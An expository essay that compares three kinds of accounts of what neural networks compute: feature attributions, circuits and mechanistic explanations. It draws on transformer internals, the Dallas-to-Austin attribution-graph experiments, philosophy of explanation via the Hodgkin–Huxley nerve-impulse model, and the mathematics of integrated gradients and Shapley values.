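# What Mechanistic Explanations of Neural Networks Add to Circuits and Feature Attributions

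## Three kinds of account of what a neural network does

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from numbers, often billions of them, that a training procedure has adjusted, rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Engineers choose the training procedure and the general layout, but they do not choose what the network ends up computing and usually do not know what it is. Interpretability is the study of what networks compute, and mechanistic interpretability is the branch that examines their internal parts to find out.

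Researchers can read every number in a network at every step and change any of them at will. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes this situation as complete knowledge at the lowest level without a matching understanding of the whole. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) points out that a language model could be written out as a single enormous formula, but the formula would not explain why the model behaves as it does in any particular context. An explanation has to leave out nearly all of this detail, and researchers disagree about what to keep.

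A feature attribution keeps only the inputs: it is a set of scores for how much each pixel or word contributed to one output. A circuit is a subset of the network's parts and connections that is enough, by some test, to produce a given behaviour. A mechanistic explanation also describes what those parts represent and why one of them can affect the next as it does. That last kind of account takes far more work, so it matters whether the extra work buys anything. One way to check is to count what-if questions. What would the network do if this word were different, if this part were missing, if this part held some other value? An account that answers more of these questions correctly has more explanatory content. (The measure comes from interventionism, the view in philosophy that causal claims are claims about what would change under a manipulation.)

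### Inside a transformer

Today's chatbots, ChatGPT and Claude among them, run on a type of network called a transformer. A transformer takes in text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every possible next token. It begins by turning each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. At each token position there is one running vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. After n layers it is a plain sum:

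hₙ = h₀ + (a₁ + m₁) + (a₂ + m₂) + … + (aₙ + mₙ)

Here h₀ is the token's initial vector, and a₁ and m₁ are what the two kinds of component in the first layer added to it. The formula leaves out a rescaling step, layer normalisation, which matters little for the general picture. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, treat this sum as a large part of why transformers suit mechanistic study. Researchers can split the final vector back into what each component added.

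The a terms come from attention heads, which move information from one token position to another. Each layer has several heads running in parallel. A head computes three shorter vectors at each position: a query, a key and a value. The better the query at one position matches the key at another, the more weight that other position gets, and the weights add up to one. The head then multiplies the weighted mix of values by another matrix and adds the result to the residual stream at the query's position.

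The m terms come from multi-layer perceptron (MLP) blocks. An MLP block computes its output at each position from that position's vector alone. It expands the vector into a longer list, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry (the original transformer set negative entries to zero), and maps the list back to the vector's original length. The entries of the longer list are the block's neurons. Roughly, heads move information between positions and MLP blocks transform it. A good deal of factual recall also seems to happen in MLP blocks.

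The entries of all these matrices are the network's weights, which stay fixed once training ends. Activations are the numbers the network computes from a given prompt using those weights, so they differ from prompt to prompt. When researchers talk about what a network "represents" at some point in its computation, they are making a claim about its activations there.

Many neurons are polysemantic, which means that they respond to several apparently unrelated things. This limits what researchers can learn by reading activations one neuron at a time, although early studies of image classifiers had some success with that method. The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition. A space of 1,000 dimensions has room for only 1,000 directions that are all at right angles, but for far more if the angles can differ slightly from 90 degrees. A network can therefore store more internal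 features than it has dimensions, though the features interfere with each other somewhat, and any single neuron will take part in many of them. If this explanation is right, the activation vector is approximately a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by a strength, and a researcher can estimate how strongly a feature is present by projecting the vector onto that feature's direction.

Barez and colleagues call all of this hypothesis. Researchers have found features that lie along curves and other shapes instead of single directions, and polysemantic neurons can appear even in networks with enough neurons for every feature. Still, these ideas have shaped the tools, the best known of which is the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite activations as a short list of active internal features.

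### Changing a running network

Observing activations reveals only correlations. To find out what a part of the network does, researchers have to change it while the network runs. Ablation removes the part's contribution by setting it to zero or to an average. Activation patching replaces the part's activation with the one it had on another input. Patching is less disruptive because the part still carries an ordinary signal, though the wrong one for the current prompt.

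The effect of a patch has a natural scale. Choose a score for the behaviour, such as how strongly the network prefers one answer over another. Measure it on the original input, on the input that supplied the activation (call it the donor), and on the original input with the patch in place. Then

recovery = (patched − original) / (donor − original)

A value near 0 means that patching this one part had little or no effect, and a value near 1 means it had about as much effect as changing the whole input.

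These tests measure faithfulness, which is how closely an explanation matches what the network does. A claim of faithfulness has to name the test used, because different tests give different results. Ablating a circuit shows whether the behaviour depends on it, while replacing everything outside the circuit with activations from a corrupted input shows whether the circuit is enough to produce the behaviour. According to Barez and colleagues, circuits rarely pass both tests while staying small, and a typical one explains 60–80% of the variation in the behaviour.

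An explanation can match a network's outputs perfectly and still be wrong about how the network produces them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore distinguish behavioural faithfulness (same outputs) from explanatory faithfulness, which requires the explanation's intermediate steps to match the network's activations layer by layer. Most published faithfulness scores for circuits measure behavioural faithfulness.

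### One prompt, three accounts

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". A person would answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. The model might do the same, or it might have memorized the ending from a very similar sentence in training. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used the prompt to find out which in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*.

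A feature attribution would presumably give high scores to "Dallas" and "capital" and low ones to "the" and "is". (These scores are hypothetical.) Such scores would suggest that the answer would change with a different city. Attribution would also reveal that a model was responding to an irrelevant word, such as "Fact". But a model that works in two steps and a model that has memorised the sentence could produce the same scores. Texas does not appear in the prompt, so it cannot receive a score.

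A circuit made of attention heads and MLP blocks might contain early blocks at the position of "Dallas", a few heads that carry their output to the last position, and later blocks that raise the probability of "Austin". With this circuit, we can answer new questions about what happens when a given head is missing, and we know where to look. But we still don't know what information the heads move, which could be the name of the city, the state, or the finished answer.

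Lindsey and colleagues drew an attribution graph, a diagram of which internal features raised or lowered the activity of others on the way to the output. They grouped the features and labelled the groups based on the kinds of text that make each feature active. In the graph, features for Dallas raise features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" raise a group labelled "say a capital", which is active when the next word should be the name of a capital. The Texas and "say a capital" groups together raise "say Austin".

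The graph describes a more readable network that only approximates the model, so the researchers tested it on the model itself. They first inhibited one group of features at a time by setting them to a negative multiple of their normal values, a stronger intervention than ablation. They found two pathways, either of which could be disrupted without the other. Inhibiting the Dallas group weakened the Texas and "say Austin" features but barely changed "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting the "capital" group weakened "say a capital" but left the Texas features unchanged. When the researchers inhibited "say a capital" itself, the model gave completions that were not capitals.

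In the more striking test, the researchers swapped the features for one state with those for another. They first ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and found that features for California filled the role of the Texas features. Then they returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". The swap also worked with other places, though the researchers had to inject the features more strongly when the place was not a U.S. state.

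The third kind of account adds predictions here. If these features stand for the state, as the label "Texas" claims, a researcher can predict that patching in their activations from the Oakland prompt will change the Dallas prompt's answer to "Sacramento". A donor prompt about San Diego should work as well as one about Oakland, and one about Houston should change nothing. A researcher with an unlabelled circuit could patch activations between the same two prompts part by part and would eventually see "Sacramento" come out, but would have had no reason to expect it at any particular place.

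Besides the two-step route, the graph contains a "shortcut" on which Dallas promotes Austin without going through Texas. The swap does not reveal how much each route contributes without intervention, because the experimenters set the strength of the injected features themselves. Some of the agreement between graph and experiment is also automatic, because the method of intervention guarantees certain effects on features in the earlier layers. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge this and so rely mainly on changes in the model's output, such as "Sacramento", which are better evidence. The example was also chosen from the method's successes, and the method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even then, it captured a small fraction of what the model was doing.

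### Words with several meanings

The word "feature" has several meanings. In "feature attribution" it means an input, as it long has in statistics and machine learning. Inside a network it can mean a direction in the activations or the thing in the world that the direction represents. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, use terms from the philosophy of mind to distinguish these last two, calling the direction the vehicle and what it represents the content. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, define a feature solely in terms of the vehicle, as any subspace of the (possibly transformed) activations, meaningful or not. Barez and colleagues also require that the structure predict a concept and have a causal effect connected with it.

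From here on, an internal feature is a property of the input or of the computation that the network represents in its activations. "The state is Texas" is such a property, and the direction that carries it is its vehicle. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, following the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, list three conditions for a network to represent a property: the activations must contain information about the property, the network must use that information, and it must be possible for the activations to be wrong about the property. The California swap meets the third condition because the network treats the state as California even though the prompt is about Dallas.

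"Mechanistic" is worse, because some of its meanings are about people. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, count four:

- research that finds the causal mechanisms by which a network gets from input to output;
- any research that describes a network's internals, causal or not;
- whatever comes out of one community, which grew up around AI safety and around the blog posts of Chris Olah and his colleagues;
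- all interpretability research on AI, language models especially.

Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020 to distinguish his work on circuits from saliency maps, the pixel-by-pixel attributions that dominated the study of image classifiers at the time. The causal sense of "mechanistic" is the one that matters for comparing explanations, with the added requirement that an explanation specify what the network's parts represent.

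That demand blurs the line between a circuit and a mechanistic explanation. The circuits in Olah and colleagues' original *Circuits* programme connected features, each with an interpretation. According to Barez and colleagues, circuits whose nodes are whole heads and MLP blocks came later, with methods that search for the smallest set of components that still does a task. Researchers now draw both sorts, and the graph for the Dallas prompt, whose nodes are features, would normally be called a circuit. The difference between the second and third kinds of account is therefore one of degree. It depends on how fully an account describes what passes between the parts, and a bare list of heads describes very little of this.

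### A definition, and a dispute about the right parts

Ayonrinde and Jaburi have proposed a stricter definition of mechanistic interpretability, under which a valid explanation must be model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable. A model-level explanation concerns the network alone, without the software around it that picks the output tokens, calls tools or chains prompts together. An ontic explanation refers to things really present in the system, rather than to fictions that merely help someone predict it. A causal-mechanistic explanation follows the process step by step from cause to effect, rather than pointing to a correlation (ice cream sales rise with temperature), a purpose (the heart is for pumping blood) or a general law. A falsifiable explanation is one that an experiment could show to be wrong. The Dallas account is falsifiable because the model could have kept answering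 "Austin" with California switched on.

The third condition is the hardest to meet because it requires a chain of causes without unexplained gaps. Hardly anything in the literature meets it. For example, the Dallas graph takes the original model's attention patterns as given, so it doesn't explain why the heads moved information where they did. It also includes "error" terms for whatever the stand-in network failed to reproduce. It is better to treat the condition as a goal to work toward.

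The definition rests on a bolder idea from Ayonrinde and Jaburi, that a network that has learned to generalise contains a unique explanation of its own behaviour and researchers are trying to recover it. Williams and colleagues think this sort of hope misleads people, and they argue against what they call the One True Decomposition, the assumption that there is a single correct way to divide a network into parts. Their example is feature splitting, in which a sparse autoencoder may yield a few broad features or many narrow ones depending on the experimenter's choices, and no principle settles which set is right. Researchers tend to regard this as a defect of the tool. Williams and colleagues reply that biologists study organisms, organs, cells and molecules without asking which level is the real one, and that a decomposition should be judged by how well it helps people understand, predict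 and intervene for some purpose.

The two positions are closer than they look, since Ayonrinde and Jaburi grant that the best explanation for a human reader depends on what the reader knows and wants to do. If an explanation is judged by how many what-if questions it answers, Williams and colleagues seem to have the stronger position. The Texas group in the Dallas graph reflects a choice about how finely to divide the network. People grouped several features by hand because the features seemed to do the same job, and they rightly did so before measuring the effects of the interventions. Someone else might have divided the features more finely, and both versions could predict "Sacramento". But this kind of pluralism doesn't make every division of a network acceptable, because a bad division will give wrong answers to what-if questions.

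### From "it is in there" to "this is how it works"

Much of the trouble in this field arises when researchers use evidence for a modest claim to support a stronger one. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) draw on neuroscience to sort these claims into kinds, which can be ranked from weakest to strongest.

The most basic kind of account claims that information is present in a network's activations. The evidence is that a probe, a small classifier that takes activations as input, can recover some fact from them. This is weak evidence about the network. Millière and Buckner suggest that if you threw block letters into a pond, you could work out the word from the ripples with good enough instruments, but nobody would say that the pond represents it. In human vision, experimenters can decode an object's category from activity across much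 of the visual system, yet only some of that activity predicts how people will categorise the object. The second kind of account claims that the network uses the information. Researchers can test this by removing or altering the information and checking whether later stages change to match.

A stronger claim is that a particular part is causally relevant, meaning that disturbing it changes the behaviour. Most ablation studies establish this much, and it is easy to read too much into them. Joshi and colleagues use the example of a chatbot that refuses harmful requests. If altering the activations at some layer changes how often it refuses, this shows only that the intervention affects refusal under the test conditions. It does not show that anyone has found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect will persist against new ways of tricking the model. Ablation can also mislead about what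 a part does. When researchers suddenly silence a certain brain region in a zebra finch, its song deteriorates at once, but birds with permanent damage to the same region recover. Hu and colleagues think the sudden silencing disrupts the circuits downstream, so the experiment shows how those circuits react rather than what the silenced region does. In transformers, ablation can instead make a part look less important than it was, because later components can partly compensate for a missing attention head.

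The next claim is therefore that the part has a stated role. To support it, a researcher has to name the operation and derive predictions from it, including predictions of what should stay the same. The inhibition experiments on the Dallas prompt were of this type. Inhibiting the "capital" features reduced the activity of "say Austin", as almost any account would predict. It did not reduce the activity of the "Texas" features, which is stronger evidence for the stated role.

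The top claim is that the roles are organised in a certain way. Hu and colleagues give an example from mice. Before a mouse makes a planned movement, neurons on both sides of its motor cortex show preparatory activity. Each side might sustain this activity alone, or the two might depend on each other. When experimenters briefly silenced one side, its activity was disrupted but quickly returned to where it should have been. When they silenced both, the activity did not recover by the end of the delay before the movement. Together, these results show that either side can sustain the activity and that the link between them lets one restore the other, which silencing only one side could not have shown.

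Hu and colleagues do not require researchers to develop the three kinds of account in order, and circuits are a good reason not to. A circuit of unlabelled heads and blocks shows how the parts are organised, by showing which feeds into which, without saying what role each one plays. Hu and colleagues add that the choice of part (neuron, feature, head or whole population) is itself a hypothesis that later results may overturn, and that the way a researcher measures will affect claims of all three kinds.

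The account of the Dallas prompt meets most of these standards. It has causal evidence for its parts, and the roles it assigns them led to successful predictions. Their organisation is only partly known. There is a route through Texas and a shortcut that bypasses it, but nobody has yet tested the two as the silencing experiments tested the two halves of the mouse's motor cortex.

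## The nerve impulse: a known causal law and the ion channels behind it

The nerve impulse is a useful case for asking what a mechanism adds, because physiologists could predict it with equations decades before they knew which parts of the cell made the equations true. Philosophers of science still disagree about whether the equations had already explained the impulse, and in debating this they have made some fairly exact proposals about what "adding explanatory content" could mean.

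### The equations and what they left out

A nerve impulse, or action potential, is a brief swing in the voltage across a nerve cell's membrane that travels along the cell's long fibre, the axon. At rest the inside of the cell is slightly negative. Sodium ions are more concentrated outside and potassium ions inside, and both carry a positive charge. Hodgkin and Huxley (1952), in *A quantitative description of membrane current and its application to conduction*, studied the squid's giant axon, which is wide enough to hold an electrode. They used an electronic device to hold the membrane at a chosen voltage and measured the current that crossed it, in effect intervening on the voltage to see how the current depended on it.

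They wrote the total current as a sum:

I = C·dV/dt + gNa·m³h·(V − ENa) + gK·n⁴·(V − EK) + gL·(V − EL)

The first term is the current that charges the membrane, which stores charge like a capacitor. Each of the others is Ohm's law for one route across the membrane: sodium, potassium and a small constant leak. The g's are conductances, at their maximum for sodium and potassium, and a bracket such as (V − ENa) is how far the voltage is from the value at which that ion would stop flowing. The quantities m, h and n lie between 0 and 1 and set how much of each conductance is available at a given moment. They change at rates that depend on the voltage. For n,

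dn/dt = α(V)·(1 − n) − β(V)·n

and m and h follow equations of the same form with their own α and β.

The impulse occurs because m, h and n change at different speeds. When the voltage passes a threshold, m rises quickly and lets sodium in, which raises both the voltage and m further. Meanwhile, h falls more slowly and shuts off the sodium, and n rises more slowly and lets potassium out, so the voltage drops back.

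Hodgkin and Huxley chose the α and β functions to fit their measurements at fixed voltages. They then let the voltage in the equations vary freely, as it does in a living axon, and calculated an impulse of about the right shape and height. The equations also produced a threshold and a short period after an impulse when a second is hard to set off. The calculated impulse travelled at 18.8 metres per second, compared with 21.2 for the real one. Modellers have since used equations of this form for almost all excitable tissues, including heart muscle, according to CellML's *Hodgkin, Huxley, 1952*, an entry in an online repository of biological models.

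Hodgkin and Huxley thought their experiments were unlikely to reveal the molecular events behind the changes in conductance, because nobody in 1952 knew the thickness or composition of the membrane. The experiments could only rule out some theories. For example, the changes seemed to depend on the voltage across the membrane and not on the current through it. Hodgkin and Huxley suggested that potassium might cross wherever four charged particles had moved into place, which would account for the fourth power of n. But they warned that equations of a very different form could probably have fitted the data just as well, and that the success of their equations was no evidence for this picture.

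The missing parts turned out to be ion channels, which are proteins that form pores through the membrane and have gates that open and close. Cartwright, Pemberton and Wieten describe in *Mechanisms, laws and explanation* how a gate works. A helical stretch of the protein carries an uneven charge, so a change in voltage contorts it, which opens the pore. The potassium channel has four subunits, each with its own voltage sensor, so the guess about four particles was a good one.

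Once physiologists knew about channels, they could answer questions that the equations leave open. By 1980 they could record from a patch of membrane containing a single working sodium channel. The current through one channel jumps on and off, and the smooth curve in the equations is the sum of the currents through a great many channels. In 1973 Clay Armstrong, Francisco Bezanilla and Eduardo Rojas had run a protein-digesting enzyme through the inside of squid axons and found that the sodium current still switched on but no longer switched off. Holding h at 1 in the equations gives the same result, but nobody could have learned from the equations that a treatment might disable h and leave m alone, or that it should work from inside the cell. Both facts make sense if part of the channel protein, on its inner side, swings in to plug the pore.

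### Does the law already explain?

In *Physical law and mechanistic explanation in the Hodgkin and Huxley model*, Craver defends Hodgkin and Huxley's own view that their model was not an explanation. The equations look like an ideal case of covering-law explanation, in which we explain an event by deducing it from general laws and particular facts, but Craver rejects that reading. As a leading mechanist, he thinks we explain what a system does by showing how its organised parts do it. On this view, even an exact relation between voltage and conductance needs explaining, and the channels explain it.

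Woodward (2014), in *Explanation in Neurobiology*, gives an interventionist account of explanation. On this account, a relation between cause and effect is explanatory if it keeps holding when someone intervenes on the cause, because we can then work out how the effect would have differed. One of his examples is a type of recurrent network model that recovers a whole memory from a fragment. Such models leave out most of what is known about neurons, but Woodward thinks they can still explain if the dependencies in them match those in the brain.

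Michael Rescorla defends a similar view for psychology, using Bayesian models of perception. These treat what a person sees as an estimate that combines the light reaching the eye with expectations from past experience. With such a model, a psychologist can work out how the estimate would have changed under different light or after a different upbringing, without knowing anything about the neurons involved. Rescorla compares these models to the ideal gas law, pV = nRT, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas. He grants that statistical mechanics, which treats the gas as a large number of tiny particles, can add to the law's explanatory power. But he holds that the law explains something even without statistical mechanics, and he thinks mechanists are committed to denying this.

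Siegel and Craver (2023), in *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations*, reply that Woodward and Rescorla have misread the mechanists. Suppose Anna heats a balloon with a hair dryer until it pops. If we ask why the balloon popped, the gas law is part of a good answer, and mechanists like Craver, who accept Woodward's theory of causation, agree. If we ask why gases expand when heated, the gas law doesn't help, because it is a mathematical statement of what we asked about. The answer to the first question is an etiological explanation, which describes what led up to the event, and the answer to the second is a constitutive explanation, which describes what goes on inside the system.

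This lets Siegel and Craver distinguish phenomenological laws from phenomenal models. A phenomenological law describes a regularity without its mechanism. Some of these laws only state correlations, like the one between a falling barometer and a storm, and explain nothing, since breaking the barometer would not prevent the storm. Others, such as the gas law, relate causes to their effects and can explain those effects. A phenomenal model gives a system's inputs and outputs but not the structure between them. This is a problem only if someone offers the model as an account of how the system works, which is like saying that a sleeping pill works because it has a "dormitive virtue", or power to cause sleep.

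A model can avoid this criticism without including every detail. Siegel and Craver would accept Woodward's memory network as a partial constitutive explanation if its organisation resembled the brain's, but not if the resemblance were limited to inputs and outputs.

By that standard, the 1952 equations are only partly phenomenal. They are more than a phenomenal model of the impulse, because they separate the sodium and potassium currents and derive the change in voltage from their timing. But their account of how the membrane changes its conductance is phenomenal, since α and β are curves fitted to data. Arnon Levy judges the model more favourably in *What was Hodgkin and Huxley's achievement?* (2014). He argues that it leaves out the molecules deliberately and explains the behaviour of the whole cell as the product of many small events. He seems to be right about the impulse, at least, because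 any large population of gates that opened and closed at the right rates would produce the same impulse, whatever the gates were made of.

### Where the law comes from

Cartwright and colleagues ask what gives rise to a causal law. Their answer is an arrangement of parts, which Cartwright calls a nomological machine because it generates laws. Under Newton's laws, for instance, the planets follow elliptical orbits because each is a small mass moving around a large one with no other strong forces nearby. With a different arrangement, the same laws would produce a different regularity.

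The arrangement of the parts in a nerve cell gives them properties they would not have alone. For example, unequal numbers of ions on the two sides of a membrane produce a voltage across it. The arrangement also determines the order of events. Because the axon is long and thin, the gates nearest the incoming signal open first and trigger the next ones along. In a rounder cell, the same gates would produce quite different behaviour.

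Cartwright and colleagues think that many mechanistic explanations are also covering-law explanations, although most mechanists see the two kinds as alternatives. From a list of parts and activities we learn what structure produces a behaviour, but to understand why it does so we need principles that the parts also obey elsewhere, such as Coulomb's law for the force between charges. They count the ion-channel explanation as both mechanistic and covering-law, and the Hodgkin–Huxley formalism as covering-law only.

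Cartwright, in *Can Structural Equations Explain How Mechanisms Explain?*, describes a pencil sharpener designed by the cartoonist Rube Goldberg, which is closer to a circuit in a neural network than the nerve cell is. Flying a kite opens a door, which lets moths out of a cage. The moths eat a flannel shirt, and as the shirt gets lighter, a shoe drops onto a switch. Several steps later, a woodpecker sharpens a pencil by pecking it. We can write each step as an equation, with 1 for yes and 0 for no: the door opens if the kite flies (D = K), the moths escape if the door opens (M = D), and so on.

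With these equations, we can predict that the pencil will stay blunt if a friend holds the door shut, and that on a day without wind we can sharpen it by freeing the woodpecker by hand instead of flying the kite. But one day the kite flies and the door stays shut, though nobody has interfered. Cartwright finds that a pulley has split. She knew to check the pulleys because she knew how the kite string ran. Indefinitely many other machines would satisfy the same equations, and many of them have no pulleys.

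Knowing the arrangement also helps people build a better machine and judge whether a cause will work somewhere new. Cartwright complains that official lists of social policies that "work" encourage people to ignore the underlying arrangement. More police patrols at crime hot spots may have reduced burglary everywhere researchers tested them, but whether they will reduce it in another town depends on that town's underlying structure.

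She concedes that nobody has to describe a machine on two levels. The equations could include a variable for whether the machine is intact, or one for each pulley. The description would need just as much information about the parts, but all of it would be in one set of equations.

### Depth as a range of what-if questions

That concession suits interventionists rather well, because they already have an account of what extra variables buy. Hitchcock and Woodward (2003), in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, start with a shallow explanation. Suppose that a plant's height Y depends on the amounts of water X₁ and fertiliser X₂ that it receives:

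Y = a₁X₁ + a₂X₂ + U

Here U stands for unknown sources of error. The equation explains the plant's height if giving the plant more water would change its height by about the predicted amount. But the equation holds only within limits, since a great deal of extra water on the last day of the growing season won't make the plant much taller. A theory of the plant's physiology should still give correct predictions in cases like this, so it offers a deeper explanation. For Hitchcock and Woodward, one generalisation is deeper than another if it can be used to answer a wider range of what-if questions about the system.

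They list seven ways in which a generalisation can do this, and the most fundamental is to turn a background condition into a variable. By Galileo's law, an object near the ground falls h = 4.9t² metres in t seconds. From Newton's laws we can derive the more general

h = ½(GM/R²)t²

where M and R are the mass and radius of the planet and G is a constant. For the Earth the factor in front of t² comes to 4.9, and for Mars to about 1.9. Newton's laws therefore explain Galileo's law as well as the falling object, because they show what the truth of Galileo's law depends on.

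Depth in this sense does not depend on how many kinds of thing a generalisation covers. If we join Galileo's law to a gas law with an "and", the result covers gases as well as falling objects, but we learn nothing new about falling. Hitchcock and Woodward also imagine two circuits of neurons, one found in animals from snails to humans and the other in a single species of snail. Generalisations about the first circuit are not deeper just because more species have it. By the same argument, finding a circuit in many language models would not by itself give us a deeper explanation of any one of them.

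The 1952 equations depend on the channels much as Galileo's law depends on the planet's mass and radius. If the channel protein had a different structure, α and β would be different functions, and if it lost its plug, h would stop mattering. An interventionist can therefore agree with Craver that the channels explain why the equations hold, and count this as answering more what-if questions, with no need for a separate kind of explanation. Woodward had defined mechanisms in these terms in 2002, in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) quotes. He required a set of organised parts, each with stable behaviour that one can change independently, and a description that shows how the overall output would vary if we changed the parts or their inputs.

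Siegel and Craver agree that the two theories belong together, but they think interventionism is incomplete. Woodward suggested to them that facts about a mechanism are among the conditions that must hold for a generalisation to be true. They accept this but reply that many other conditions must hold too. An axon won't fire if it is frozen, for example, but its temperature is not one of its parts. A theory of mechanisms needs a way to tell which conditions are parts, and philosophers have not agreed on one.

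They also warn that the answer to a what-if question can be true and still explain nothing. Removing a brain region might abolish a memory only because the surgery made neighbouring tissue swell. Or a region might become active whenever someone remembers something, but only because it lies downstream of the regions responsible for memory. These are good reasons not to trust any single experiment, but they are a weaker objection to the measure as a whole, because a researcher who picked the wrong region would get other what-if questions wrong. For example, she would predict that silencing the region without causing any swelling would abolish the memory, when in fact the memory would survive.

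Hitchcock and Woodward admit that depth and accuracy can also conflict. A rule of thumb fitted to a narrow set of cases often predicts those cases better than a deep theory does. So we can't always rank two explanations by how many what-if questions they answer, because one may answer more questions while the other answers fewer but more precisely.

### The measure for networks

A feature-level description of a neural network adds explanatory content if it correctly answers what-if questions that the circuit or the feature attribution does not answer. It does not have to replace either of them, just as the discovery of ion channels did not replace the equations for the nerve impulse.

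Cartwright's pencil sharpener helps show where such questions might come from. A circuit of unlabelled heads and MLP blocks is like her list of equations without the key to the letters. We know that D follows K, and we can predict what happens if D is stuck at 0, but we don't know that D is a door. Describing what each part represents supplies the key, as the label "Texas" did for the Dallas prompt.

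The pulleys correspond to a further kind of knowledge, about why one part can affect another. In a transformer, an attention head responds to a feature if the feature's direction lines up with a direction the head's matrices pick out. The arithmetic of that match is the same in every transformer, so it can serve as the general law here, as Coulomb's law does in the nerve cell. If we know the directions, we can predict which changes to an activation will alter the head's behaviour and which equally large changes will not.

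Some feature labels will fail the test. If all we knew about a group of features was that the model names capitals when they are active, calling the group "say a capital" would explain no more than saying that opium causes sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue."

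## Image classifiers: what a map of important inputs leaves out

An image classifier takes in the pixels of a picture and outputs a score for each of a fixed list of labels, such as "horse" or "car". Researchers who want to know why it favoured one label can score each pixel by how much it contributed to that result. They can then display the pixel scores as a second picture, called a saliency map or heatmap, in which the highest-scoring pixels are brightest. Much of the debate over what feature attribution can and can't show has been about these maps.

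### The horse and the source tag

Attribution is most useful when it reveals something nobody thought to look for. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) compared two classifiers trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. One was a deep neural network, and the other was an older kind of classifier based on statistical summaries called Fisher vectors. Both recognised horses well. The researchers drew heatmaps with layer-wise relevance propagation, which distributes the output score backwards through each layer to the pixels.

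The network's heatmap highlighted the horse and its rider, while the older classifier's was brightest on a tag in the lower left corner that gave the photograph's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag. According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the organisers of the PASCAL VOC competition and its entrants had missed the tags for years.

Lapuschkin and colleagues then cut the tag out of horse pictures, which made the older classifier's decision much weaker but hardly changed the network's. When they pasted a tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the older classifier switched from "car" to "horse". They also sorted the network's heatmaps into clusters and found that it relied on an irrelevant cue too. It recognised some aeroplanes by the padding that software had added at the edges to make the pictures square.

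Anyone deciding whether to use the horse classifier needs to know that it depends on the tag, but has little use for an account of how it detects the tag. However, the heatmap only suggested where to cut. Cutting and pasting the tag showed how the classifier responds when the tag is removed or added. The heatmap alone could not show whether the classifier relied on the lettering or would have responded the same way to any pale marks in that corner.

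### Two ways to share out the credit

Two of the most widely used attribution methods compare the input x with a baseline x′, which stands for the absence of information. For a picture, the baseline might be all black. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced one of these methods, integrated gradients. The gradient is the rate at which the output changes as one input changes slightly. At x itself it can be misleading, because the output may have levelled off. If the output climbs from 0 to 1 as an input goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat after that, the gradient at 2 is zero, even though that input is the only reason the output is 1. Integrated gradients therefore averages the gradient along a straight line from the baseline to the input:

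IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here F is the network's output, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The scores add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness.

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built the method known as SHAP on it. Suppose we switch the inputs from their baseline values to their actual values one at a time and credit each input with the change it makes. The credit depends on the order, so the Shapley value averages over every order:

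φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of inputs other than i. Here n is the number of inputs, and v(S) is the output when the inputs in S have their actual values and the rest have their baseline values. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before input i. A 100-by-100-pixel picture has 10,000! orders, so software has to approximate the sum.

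Integrated gradients and SHAP were each introduced with a claim to be the only method that meets certain reasonable requirements. The original claim for integrated gradients had counterexamples, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, proved four repaired versions. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) did similar work for SHAP. The two methods can still disagree. For example, if a function returns the smaller of two inputs, min(x₁, x₂), with x₁ = 1, x₂ = 3 and a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁, while the Shapley value gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues think the choice between these answers is somewhat subjective. But there is only one answer to what would happen if x₂ were 0. The output would drop to 0, even though integrated gradients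 gives x₂ a score of zero.

### AND and OR

The two methods can also agree and still leave the what-if question open. Imagine a simplified classifier with two inputs: x is 1 if the picture contains a horse, and y is 1 if it contains a source tag. An AND classifier answers "horse" only if both are present, and an OR classifier does so if either is. Smooth versions of the two functions are

AND(x, y) = xy

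OR(x, y) = x + y − xy

When both classifiers receive a picture of a horse with a tag, x = y = 1. The baseline is 0 for both inputs, and the inputs can be switched on in either order. Under AND, the second input switched on raises the output from 0 to 1 and gets all the credit. Under OR, the first one does. Averaging over the two orders gives each input half the credit in both classifiers.

Integrated gradients gives the same scores. On the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), both inputs equal α. The gradient of AND with respect to x is y, and the gradient of OR with respect to x is 1 − y, so the scores for x are

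AND: ∫₀¹ α dα = ½

OR: ∫₀¹ (1 − α) dα = ½

and by symmetry y gets one half too. Yet if we cut out the tag, the AND classifier's output falls to 0 and the OR classifier's stays at 1. Someone with only the scores could not tell which will happen.

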